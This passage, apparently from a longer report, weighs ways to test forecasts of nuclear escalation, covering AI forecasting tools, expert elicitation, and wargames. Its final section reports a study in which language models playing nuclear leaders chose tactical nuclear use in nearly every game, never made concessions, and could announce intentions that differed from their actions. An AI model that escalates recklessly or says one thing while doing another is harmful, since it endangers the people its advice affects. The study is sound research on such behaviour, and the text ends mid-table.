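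The list should include conditional questions, because A's leader wants to know what B will do *if* A bombs the airfield. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. A tool's overall score may therefore overstate its accuracy on the questions that matter most to A.

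### Whether near-term accuracy identifies the right long-term view

The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked whether accurate forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe differently from less accurate ones. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares accuracy on those 38 questions with the same people's estimates of long-run risk. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

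The study found that good and bad near-term forecasters were about equally likely to be alarmed, so an official could not have settled the argument by listening to whoever had the better record. This doesn't show that near-term skill is useless for judging long-run estimates, because nobody knows which of those estimates are correct. The participants were also close in skill, with the most and least accurate groups differing by only 0.18 standard deviations, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of individual skill. Both facts would hide a modest correlation between skill and alarm.

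Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, which should worry anyone relying on proxies. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or trends that moved slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that even the median beat "no change". A test for A's tool needs enough questions on which something does change, because otherwise a forecaster who says "0%" in every crisis would score well.

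The same tournament shows that good forecasters can underestimate abrupt change. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did. The superforecasters were no worse than the specialists across all 38 questions, so nobody could have anticipated this error from their overall record.

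AI forecasters may have the same habit. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for most questions, but nuclear use would be an exception. A score averaged over ordinary months provides almost no evidence of how a tool handles such exceptions.

### Hindcasts and the known ending

The staff could use old crises instead of waiting for new ones. In a *hindcast*, a forecaster predicts a past event as if its outcome were unknown. For example, the staff could give the tool the reports that American analysts had on 19 September 1962 and ask whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. The tool would probably say yes, because its training data include thousands of accounts of the missile crisis that October.

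Alur and colleagues call this problem foreknowledge bias and describe two ways it arises. A model may have learned the outcome in training, so any fixed set of test questions becomes less useful as newer models come out. A search tool may also return the answer, for example from an old web page that someone has since updated. They found it surprisingly hard to enforce a cut-off date. They built a procedure to detect leaks, and also tested their system on markets that were still open, where the outcome could not leak because nobody knew it.

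Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found that models told to "forget" later events do not behave like models that never learned of them. The staff might disguise the case by renaming the countries and moving the missiles to another island, but the model may still recognise it. Changing enough details to prevent that may remove information that a good analyst would have used.

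A perfect score on hindcasts of nuclear use may also reflect a single fact in the model's training data, that no crisis since 1945 has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. The model can get every case right from that fact alone, without identifying the crisis.

The staff could run the hindcast on a model trained only on texts written before the crisis, so that it could not have learned the outcome. But there is far less text from before 1962 than from today, so the model would be weaker than the tool they mean to use, and its results would be little evidence of how well that tool works. A better option, at least for intent estimates, is to use archives that are still closed. If a government is due to release its cabinet minutes next year, the staff can ask the tool now why the ministers acted as they did, lock the answer, and compare it with the minutes when they appear. Since the tool may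 repeat a reason historians have already guessed, the staff can also put the question to a few historians and see whether the tool does better.

### Five steps to nuclear use

Another approach avoids forecasting nuclear use directly. The staff divide the path into steps, forecast each one, and multiply. They might use these five, each conditional on all the steps before it:

1. B attacks A's mainland.
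2. A mobilises its reserves.
3. B puts its nuclear forces on higher alert.
4. B moves warheads to its launchers.
5. B uses a nuclear weapon.

If the tool gives each of the five steps a 10% chance, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. If the tool is wrong by a factor of two at every step, always in the same direction, that combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 32.

| True chance of each step | Chance of all five |
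|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 3,125 |

If all five steps are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. Independent errors would partly cancel. If each estimate were equally likely to be double or half the true value, then of the 32 possible combinations, 20 would make the product wrong by a factor of two, ten by a factor of eight, and two by a factor of 32. But the estimates all come from one tool. If it is biased towards the status quo when forecasting a mobilisation, it probably has the same bias when forecasting an alert.

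Such an error would barely change the score on an ordinary accuracy test. When an event has a true chance of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one who says 10% has an expected score of 0.17. That 0.01 difference is smaller than the 0.017 by which superforecasters once led the best models. Two tools with nearly equal leaderboard scores could still differ by a factor of 32 in their estimates of the chance that B climbs all five steps.

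Dropping the condition made the Kherson estimate sound too alarming. Here it would make the product far too small, because nuclear alerts are rare in ordinary months but may be quite likely after an attack on the mainland and a mobilisation.

The five steps also describe only one path. B might fire a weapon without a visible alert, or by accident. The Swift Centre's forecasts for India and Pakistan show how much other paths can matter. By the panel's figures, the path through a large clash contributes 8.5% × 3.3%, or about 0.28%, to the nuclear risk, and the path without one contributes 91.5% × 0.1%, or about 0.09%. Multiplying only along the path through a large clash would therefore miss about a quarter of the risk.

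The staff can test forecasts of the lower steps because governments attack and mobilise often enough to provide a record, and nuclear alerts have happened a few times. Experts have estimated probabilities for the highest thresholds, as in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, but the staff cannot test forecasts of the last step. If the first four probabilities were exactly right but the fifth was 10% instead of the true 50%, their product would be five times too low.

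### When skill on strikes would carry over

A tool's good record on strikes and mobilisations counts in favour of its nuclear forecasts only if leaders decide about nuclear weapons in much the way they decide about conventional ones. They may do so, with a president who is losing a war simply treating nuclear weapons as the next option. But they may see nuclear use as a different kind of act, because of a taboo or because it might destroy their own country. A tool that has learned how governments choose air strikes would then probably overstate the danger. Even among people, skill in one field often fails to carry over to another, as Alur and colleagues note in their review of research on superforecasters.

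The tool's calibration would also have to hold for very small probabilities. The Bridgewater researchers found that language models hedge too much, so that an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They correct for this by pushing every forecast away from 50%. One simple way to do this is to raise the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, a forecast of 60% becomes 65%. But a forecast of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, becomes odds of about 1 to 985, or 0.1%. A developer who tuned the correction on ordinary questions could therefore cut a forecast of nuclear escalation tenfold without noticing. The staff can check for this by collecting the tool's forecasts below 2% on ordinary subjects and counting how many of the events happened.

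The evidence would also need to be of similar quality. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters' great advantage is that they can read and analyse in half an hour what would take a person a week. One agent, for example, worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But B will not publish its launch plans, and what it lets A see may be meant to mislead. Separate scores for crises in which one side used deception would show how much of the advantage remains.

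The staff can examine some of these conditions one threshold at a time. They could rank several tools by their scores on mobilisations, then check whether the ranking holds for limited strikes and then for nuclear alerts. If the best tool on mobilisations is only average on strikes, there is little reason to expect it to be the best on nuclear use. If the ranking holds through alerts, A's leader has a reason to prefer the top-ranked tool. That would still not show that the tool's 5% forecast for nuclear use is closer to the truth than 1% or 20%, because even the best tool can be wrong by a large factor on a step where none of them has been tested.

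## Ask experts, and test the experts

A's staff can ask people who have spent years studying nuclear strategy or B's government about the last step, from warheads on launchers to a nuclear explosion. Booker, a statistician, warns in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that such people may be the only source of information about rare events for a long time, and therefore recommends *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. A good procedure shows what the experts believe and why, but the staff also have to test them on questions whose answers can be checked to find out whether they are right.

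### How a formal elicitation runs

The organisers begin by choosing the experts. In 2004 the American senator Richard Lugar and his staff picked 132 specialists they knew, and 85 of them answered a questionnaire on nuclear and other attacks. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, note that results from such a list apply only to the kind of people on it. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, were more systematic. They required at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They also asked candidates to name two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Even so, they had very few participants from eastern Europe or eastern Asia. A's staff could easily make the same mistake and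 assemble a panel on B with nobody who has lived there.

The question put to experts needs as much care as any other forecasting question. Lugar asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world within ten years, but did not say who might attack or what would count as an attack. In an example from Booker, two experts both say that nuclear use is likely within ten years, but one considers terrorism likely and war between states improbable, while the other believes the reverse. Nobody will notice this disagreement unless the interviewer asks for their reasons.

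Interviewers also try to limit bias. Experts tend to stick to their first answer, and groups of them drift towards the view of their most influential member. Booker recommends interviewing experts face to face and having them explain their reasoning as they go. Ideally, one interviewer knows the subject and another knows elicitation. Some biases are hard to tell from honest disagreement. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz sees evidence that deterrence works in the same history that convinces his colleague Scott Sagan it is prone to fail. Booker sees wishful thinking in both readings, though one of them may be right.

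The form of the answer matters too. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range political forecasts on a scale with 10% steps. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that 65% of the answers were zero. On that scale, an expert who puts the chance of nuclear use at 4% and one who puts it at one in a million would both answer zero. A's staff could instead let experts answer in odds, such as 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000, and ask for a low and a high value around each answer. People usually make such ranges too narrow. According to Booker, a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time can be two or even three times too narrow.

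Finally, someone has to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance that B uses a nuclear weapon at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is about 12% and their median is 1%. The mean depends mostly on the expert who said 50%, while the median would be the same if that expert had said 2%. Averaging works well if the experts have the same information and make random mistakes that cancel out. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that it can waste knowledge if each expert knows something different. If four experts are guessing and the fifth has just read B's launch orders, the staff should rely on the fifth. Booker would rather give a decision-maker the full range of answers than one figure. If the staff need one figure, Booker would weight the experts equally unless there is a good reason and a good method for weighting them differently.

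### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their accuracy. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions, called *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Each answer is a quantity, for which the expert gives three numbers: a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. If an expert's stated chances are accurate, then over 20 questions we would expect about one true value to fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value.

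The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would differ from the expected pattern at least as much as this expert's answers did. The three experts in the table are invented.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
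| Expert 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

The third expert's ranges missed 12 of the 20 true values. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges three times too narrow would miss about that many, so such an expert is not unusual by Booker's account. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If all three experts gave equally informative ranges and the cut-off excluded only the third, the first would get about 90% of the weight and the second about 10%.

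Booker advises against using the method for nuclear deterrence, arguing that experts need immediate, frequent and relevant feedback to become calibrated, which weather forecasters get and nuclear strategists don't. This is a good argument against expecting to train anyone to forecast nuclear use. But Cooke's weights only require experts to take a test, not to learn from it. The main difficulty is finding relevant seed questions, which should draw on the same knowledge as the question the leader cares about.

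Some seed questions could be about facts that A's intelligence service knows and outside experts don't, such as how many hours B's launchers took to disperse in each of its last ten exercises. The staff could ask 20 of these in an afternoon, but they would mostly test knowledge of B's forces. Someone who knows how fast a launcher can move may not be able to predict what B's president will do with it.

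Questions about which countries will acquire nuclear weapons come closer to asking about a political decision, and experts did better than other people on such questions in Tetlock's old forecasts. In each round, he asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. Specialists had no such advantage in forecasting changes to national borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

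Even the success with proliferation rests on at most 15 specialists and on three countries whose status changed: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022. A ranking of experts can therefore depend on whether the event that A's staff are worried about has happened.

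Williams and colleagues more recently asked experts about events before 2030, so their answers can soon be checked. The median expert gave a 25% chance to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the same to Iran acquiring nuclear weapons. Because these are yes-or-no questions, the staff would use a Brier score instead of Cooke's ranges. None of the questions tests a judgment about when a leader will fire, but the results could still identify badly overconfident experts, whom A's staff would do better to exclude.

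### Thirty-six experts and six thresholds

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops on how a crisis might become a nuclear war. The first, in Washington, dealt with North Korea, the second, in London, with Russia, and the third, at Stanford, with China. Altogether 36 people took part, among them nuclear-policy specialists, country experts, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, and in every crisis 25 people had already died. Participants then estimated how likely the crisis was to move up this ladder:

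| Threshold | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis |
| 1 | 100 more people die |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state |

Everyone estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also add shortcuts, such as a jump from an alert straight to an attack on an American state. They discussed how the crisis might cross each threshold but kept their numbers private to avoid anchoring on one another's. The organisers then used each person's numbers to calculate the chance of nuclear use and of all-out nuclear war, which they defined as reaching threshold 5.

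In one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out war differed by a factor of 100 billion billion. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out war would be 11 seconds on the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on the lowest.

Part of this gap comes from multiplying several probabilities. If both people had imagined the crisis crossing five thresholds one at a time, the first would have given each step a probability of about 62% and the second less than 0.01%, which is still an enormous disagreement. The study acknowledges that one chance in 10 billion and one in a quadrillion both amount to "it won't happen". But estimates differed by many orders of magnitude even when the organisers excluded the top and bottom 15%. They had hoped to learn whether crises with North Korea are more dangerous than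 crises with Russia or China, but the spread was far too wide to tell.

During the discussions, most participants stressed how hard it is to foresee the course of a crisis, but they were much more confident when they gave probabilities. There are 16 possible paths from the opening crisis to an attack on an American state. On average, participants gave a 70–75% chance that such an attack, if it came, would follow the path they considered most likely. If all paths were equally likely, the figure would be about 6%. Yet participants disagreed about which path was most likely, choosing between five and eight different ones for each crisis. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war would follow directly from the opening crisis, while another was certain that the crisis would cross every threshold first.

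The design may have exaggerated this confidence. Shortcuts were optional, and anyone who left them all blank was automatically counted as certain of the step-by-step path. The study found no link between the number of shortcuts people filled in and their confidence, but it checked only people who filled in at least one.

Participants also disagreed about whether the cause of a crisis still matters after the first nuclear explosion. One expected the four North Korean crises to unfold quite differently up to that point and identically afterwards. Another expected three of the four to begin in almost the same way and to differ in important ways after first use. If the first participant is right, A's leader should not count on B showing restraint after first use because the dispute was only about a strait.

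The workshops found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and their estimates, but with only 36 people and such scattered answers, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Earlier studies had found subject specialists more pessimistic than skilled forecasters. Still, A's leader cannot settle a dispute between a general and a country specialist by assuming that one profession judges the danger more accurately.

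The results were fairly consistent on some points. In about two-thirds of cases, a participant's estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an American state. The estimates also implied a 40–45% chance that an adversary that alerted its nuclear forces would do so before 100 more people had died. The study therefore recommends more work on preventing early alerts. Researchers could partly check the alert estimate against real alerts.

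According to the study, the spread comes from deep disagreement about escalation rather than from the forecasting itself. This is probably mostly true, but some participants did not know what a conditional probability was when they arrived, and some still struggled after practising. Arguing over the actual numbers might have corrected some mistakes, though the organisers fear it might also have made people conform.

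### Skilled forecasters and the 2045 survey

Even people with excellent forecasting records can disagree widely about nuclear risk. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight of them estimated the risk of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, a factor of four million. No weapon exploded over London that month, which favours the lowest estimate over the highest by only about 1.0002 to 1.

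In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The superforecasters' estimates are closer together than the experts', partly because they are lower. The 75th percentile is about 15 times the 25th for superforecasters and about 18 times for experts. An official who hears only "experts say 5%" won't learn that a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 18.5% or more.

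It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters have better records on short-range questions, but in the 2022 tournament accurate and inaccurate forecasters were about equally worried about long-run risks. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys, yet 50 of the 151 gave at least one forecast that contradicted another or their own written reasons. The researchers excluded those forecasts.

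One result is directly relevant to the claim that a conflict will stay limited. If someone deliberately used a nuclear weapon before 2030, the median expert would multiply their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by four. An expert who started at 5% would move to 20%, and would still think that nuclear weapons probably won't kill 10 million people by 2045. This resembles the optimism in the Carnegie workshops. The experts' answers again varied widely, and a quarter would multiply their estimate by more than 31.

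### The Lugar forecast, ten years later

Nobody will be able to score the 2045 question for almost two decades, but the forecast period in Lugar's survey, published in 2005, has already ended. Seventy-nine experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Their average was 29.2%, their median was 20%, and individual answers ran from 0 to 100%. There was no nuclear attack in those ten years, and there has been none since.

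The outcome doesn't justify Booker and colleagues' conclusion that the experts' predictive ability was poor. The average forecast of a 29.2% chance of an attack implied a 70.8% chance of no attack, which is what happened. Its Brier score is 0.085, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The reanalysis itself uses a slightly different formula, under which the experts' average implied a 75% chance of a decade without an attack.

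It then compares this 75% with the share of experts who answered exactly 0%, which was about 1%, and treats the gap as evidence of failure. By that standard, an expert who gave an attack a 1% chance was wrong. It also extends the experts' five-year forecast, which averaged 16.4%, over 15 years and gets a 61% chance of no attack. It describes results of this kind as no better than flipping a coin, but a forecast of about 60% can be exactly right.

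All seventy-nine answers can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one analyst had said 29% and another 5%. They would have given a quiet decade chances of 71% and 95%, so the quiet decade favours the second analyst by about 1.3 to 1, however many colleagues each of them had. Booker and colleagues also calculate a margin of error around the average, from 21% to 39%, with a formula meant for yes-or-no data. At best, such a margin describes how the average might vary from one group of similar experts to another, not whether 29% was a good estimate of the danger.

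The survey's other questions provide slightly more evidence. On average, the experts gave a 32.6% chance of a major biological attack by terrorists within ten years, 30.5% for a chemical attack and 39.8% for a radiological one. By the reanalysis's count, none of these happened either. If the four risks were independent, the averages implied only about a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen. This is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because the risks are correlated and the experts' errors probably are too. The reanalysis also wrongly gives an 82% chance of no attack for both chemical and radiological weapons, when its own formula and the experts' averages imply about 74% and 67%.

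A more sensible calculation in the same paper treats the spread of the experts' answers as a prior and the decade without an attack as one observation. This lowers the average chance of a nuclear attack in ten years from 29.2% to 23.2%. The paper presents this only as an illustration, but it shows much better how far one outcome should change anyone's estimate.

Any expert who said 100% was wrong. Thirteen experts gave an answer from 50 to 59%, but only one answered in the forties and one in the sixties. Most of the 13 probably said 50%, and some may have meant that they had no idea. These answers don't explain the high average, which is still about 25% if we assume all 13 said exactly 50% and leave them out.

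The survey has a more basic weakness for A's leader, because nearly four in five respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. Even if these experts had forecast terrorism very well, that would be little reason to trust their predictions about B's president.

Lugar warned that this was not a scientific poll, but few people who used his figures passed the warning on. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey. Fourteen explicitly criticised it, and another 15 raised doubts but used its numbers anyway. Booker and colleagues now think it would be more useful to ask experts how a nuclear war might start than how likely one is. A's leader would benefit from hearing the possible paths to war, but the Carnegie participants disagreed about those as well. The leader also needs to know whether striking the airfield is more dangerous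 than offering terms, which is a question about probability.

### When experts and the tool agree

Suppose A's staff consult ten experts, who all put the chance of nuclear use at about 5%, and the decision-support tool gives the same estimate. Their agreement adds evidence only if they have some accuracy to begin with and don't share the same mistakes, though the leader will probably find it reassuring anyway. For example, two advisers who are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and whose mistakes are independent, will be right about 84% of the time when they agree. If one copies the other, the figure stays at 70%. Nobody has established that experts or tools have any accuracy in predicting nuclear use, and there are good reasons to doubt that they make different mistakes.

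Nuclear experts belong to a small community, study the same few crises and read one another's work. Graham Stacey and Tong Zhao took part in the Carnegie workshops and gave interviews that informed the 2045 survey. Andreas Persbo, one of the survey's authors, also took part in the workshops. Similar results from the two studies are therefore not fully independent. Experts can also agree closely and be wrong, as they were in September 1962 about Soviet missiles in Cuba.

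Some researchers use agreement as a substitute for outcomes that are decades away. Williams and colleagues used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants predict the median expert's forecast and are ranked by how close they come. They cite evidence that forecasts made this way can be as accurate as forecasts rewarded against real outcomes, but warn that this may not hold for long-range questions. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median for a nuclear catastrophe were also the most alarmed, with a median estimate of 25%. Because reciprocal scoring rewards knowing the consensus, it cannot show whether these experts were poor forecasters or were right and unaware of how few colleagues agreed with them.

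An AI tool is likely to be even less independent, because its training data may include the experts' articles and the surveys themselves. If it gives 5%, it may be repeating the survey median, much as some AI forecasters repeat a market price, or it may have reached 5% by sound reasoning. The staff can't tell which from the number alone, but they can ask both the tool and the experts to describe the path to nuclear use behind their estimates. Different paths would reveal a disagreement that the similar numbers hid. If the paths match, that might only mean the tool was trained on the experts' articles.

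Wide disagreement is easier to interpret. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a billion about the same event on the same evidence, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the staff can tell without waiting for an outcome.

A's staff can test how much weight to give agreement between the tool and the experts by asking both the same questions about mobilisations and limited strikes, then comparing their mistakes once the answers are known. If both mostly get the same questions wrong, the staff should count their shared 5% estimate as little more than one opinion. If they get different questions wrong and both do well overall, their agreement deserves more weight, at least for events like those in the test.

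## Use simulated crises, and judge what they prove

Real crises are scarce, so A's staff may simulate them. They could have ten officers play out the crisis over the strait every week for a year, with half of them acting as B's government. They could also have language models play both sides and finish thousands of crises in a few days. Either way, the staff would see players decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon. But B's president would not be making those decisions, so a simulated crisis is evidence about B only if the players behave as B's leaders would.

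### What people do in wargames

Strategists were already arguing about the value of such games in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each built a game about politics and war. One division hoped to predict international politics with quantitative methods. The other thought politics was closer to an art, and used its game to study how people exercise intuition and judgment.

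For a long time there was little data for either purpose. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues note in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that past wargames were often exploratory one-offs and did not always collect data rigorously. Proud Prophet, a famous American game played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that devastated the world. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), it shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That is a lot of influence for one game, because a single outcome can show how a war might escalate but not how often it would.

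Experimental wargames are meant to supply data that historical cases can't. Researchers run the same scenario many times, randomly vary one feature, and count what players do. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did this with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

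The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against it. Some teams had both conditions, some had one, and some had neither. No team used a nuclear weapon in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9% used a nuclear weapon.

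Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. Among teams with that weapon, 21% of those safe from attack themselves went nuclear, compared with 11% of those that were also vulnerable. These percentages suggest that about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that had it would be about 1 in 500.

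This result is useful because most scholars had worried about the opposite case, in which a state fears losing control of its missiles and fires them early. Most players who were only vulnerable said the vulnerability made them more careful. Having the cyber weapon made teams bolder, and they seem to have trusted it too much. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their second plan.

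*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players compete for towns, resources and territory. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had low-yield ones and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Critics of low-yield weapons fear that leaders would find them easier to use. In the game, the extra weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. The paper's regression implies that somebody used one in about 73% of games, with or without the extra weapons.

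Reddie and Goldblum then put similar situations to 208 people in a survey, and the extra weapons made a large difference. About a third of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, compared with at least 60% when they also had the others. The article gives two slightly different figures for this effect, but both lead to the same conclusion. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the game and the survey. The 95% confidence interval for how much the extra weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use runs from 0.7 to 1.6 in the game and lies at or above 1.8 in the survey.

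The article also analyzes the results by player, which gives 850 observations. The estimates for nuclear use in this analysis match those for the 425 games to three decimal places, as they would if each game had been entered twice, so the extra observations probably add no evidence.

Across these two projects, the rate of nuclear use ranged from 0% to 73%, so it depends on the game. SIGNAL players sit alone at a web browser and try for the highest score, and some came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In Schneider and colleagues' game, a player has to persuade a cabinet, and one reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. SIGNAL players also know that the fifth round is the last, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the implied rate fell from 73% to about 61% in games with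 only high-yield weapons.

A's staff should therefore ignore the overall rate and compare versions of the same game that differ in only one feature. Even the differences they find may not hold elsewhere, as the case of low-yield weapons shows.

### How a game differs from a crisis

Nobody dies in a wargame, so players may take risks that a president would not. Long games with detailed scenarios reduce this problem somewhat. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". But it is hard to know how much of a president's fear a three-hour session can reproduce.

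The players also aren't leaders. In Schneider and colleagues' sample, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. Reddie and Goldblum found little difference between games with more and fewer players who had relevant education, knowledge or jobs. That is mildly reassuring about using students, but it doesn't show whether a head of government would behave like either group. A's staff would also have their own officers play B. If the staff wrongly believe that B's president is a gambler, the officers will gamble, and the game will seem to confirm the belief.

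Games also push people to act, since players usually come expecting to do something. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that most participants in its crisis games felt a natural pull to escalate, though they expected little advantage from it. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and looks for the answer in the political difficulties of crossing the threshold, which scenarios tend to omit. For example, a real president might have to deal with a defence minister who threatens to resign. Players can still resist the pull to act, as more than 90% of Schneider and colleagues' teams did when they refrained from nuclear use after an invasion and a nuclear threat.

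In many games an umpire decides what each move leads to. If A's team bombs the airfield and the umpire announces that B has sent warheads to its launchers, everything that follows depends on the umpire's theory of B. Schneider and colleagues avoided this by having no umpire or opponent, and by telling players that the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first. This made the 115 teams comparable, but the game can't show how the other state would respond to a move, which is what A's leader wants to know. SIGNAL has live opponents and fixed rules. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons on the map, and a low-yield one destroys one. Whoever wrote those rules decided how bad a nuclear strike is, so the results still depend on that person's judgment, as they would on an umpire's.

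### Twenty-one games between language models

Language models make it easy to rerun a game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

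Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast their opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital. The models received a description of each action but not the number the program used to score it. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told.

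In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. At least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76% of games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level and once because Gemini chose it.

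The 95% may include a few games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher ones are threats to destroy cities. Excluding those games would hardly change the overall finding, because the models showed very little restraint of other kinds. None ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. In a shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, although they had been reminded of what it would do.

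GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between games with and without a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It would have seemed cautious if tested only in the open-ended games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the two effects are hard to separate. The instructions for one of these scenarios included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action," so a model that fired a nuclear weapon in it may have been doing what it was told.

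A's leader has to choose by evening, so the staff should test whether a deadline changes their own tool's advice. They could give it the strait crisis twice, once with a decision due tonight and once with no time limit, and keep everything else the same.

### How well the models predicted each other

Payne's forecasts are the part of the study closest to what A's tool does. The scoring scale runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

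| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
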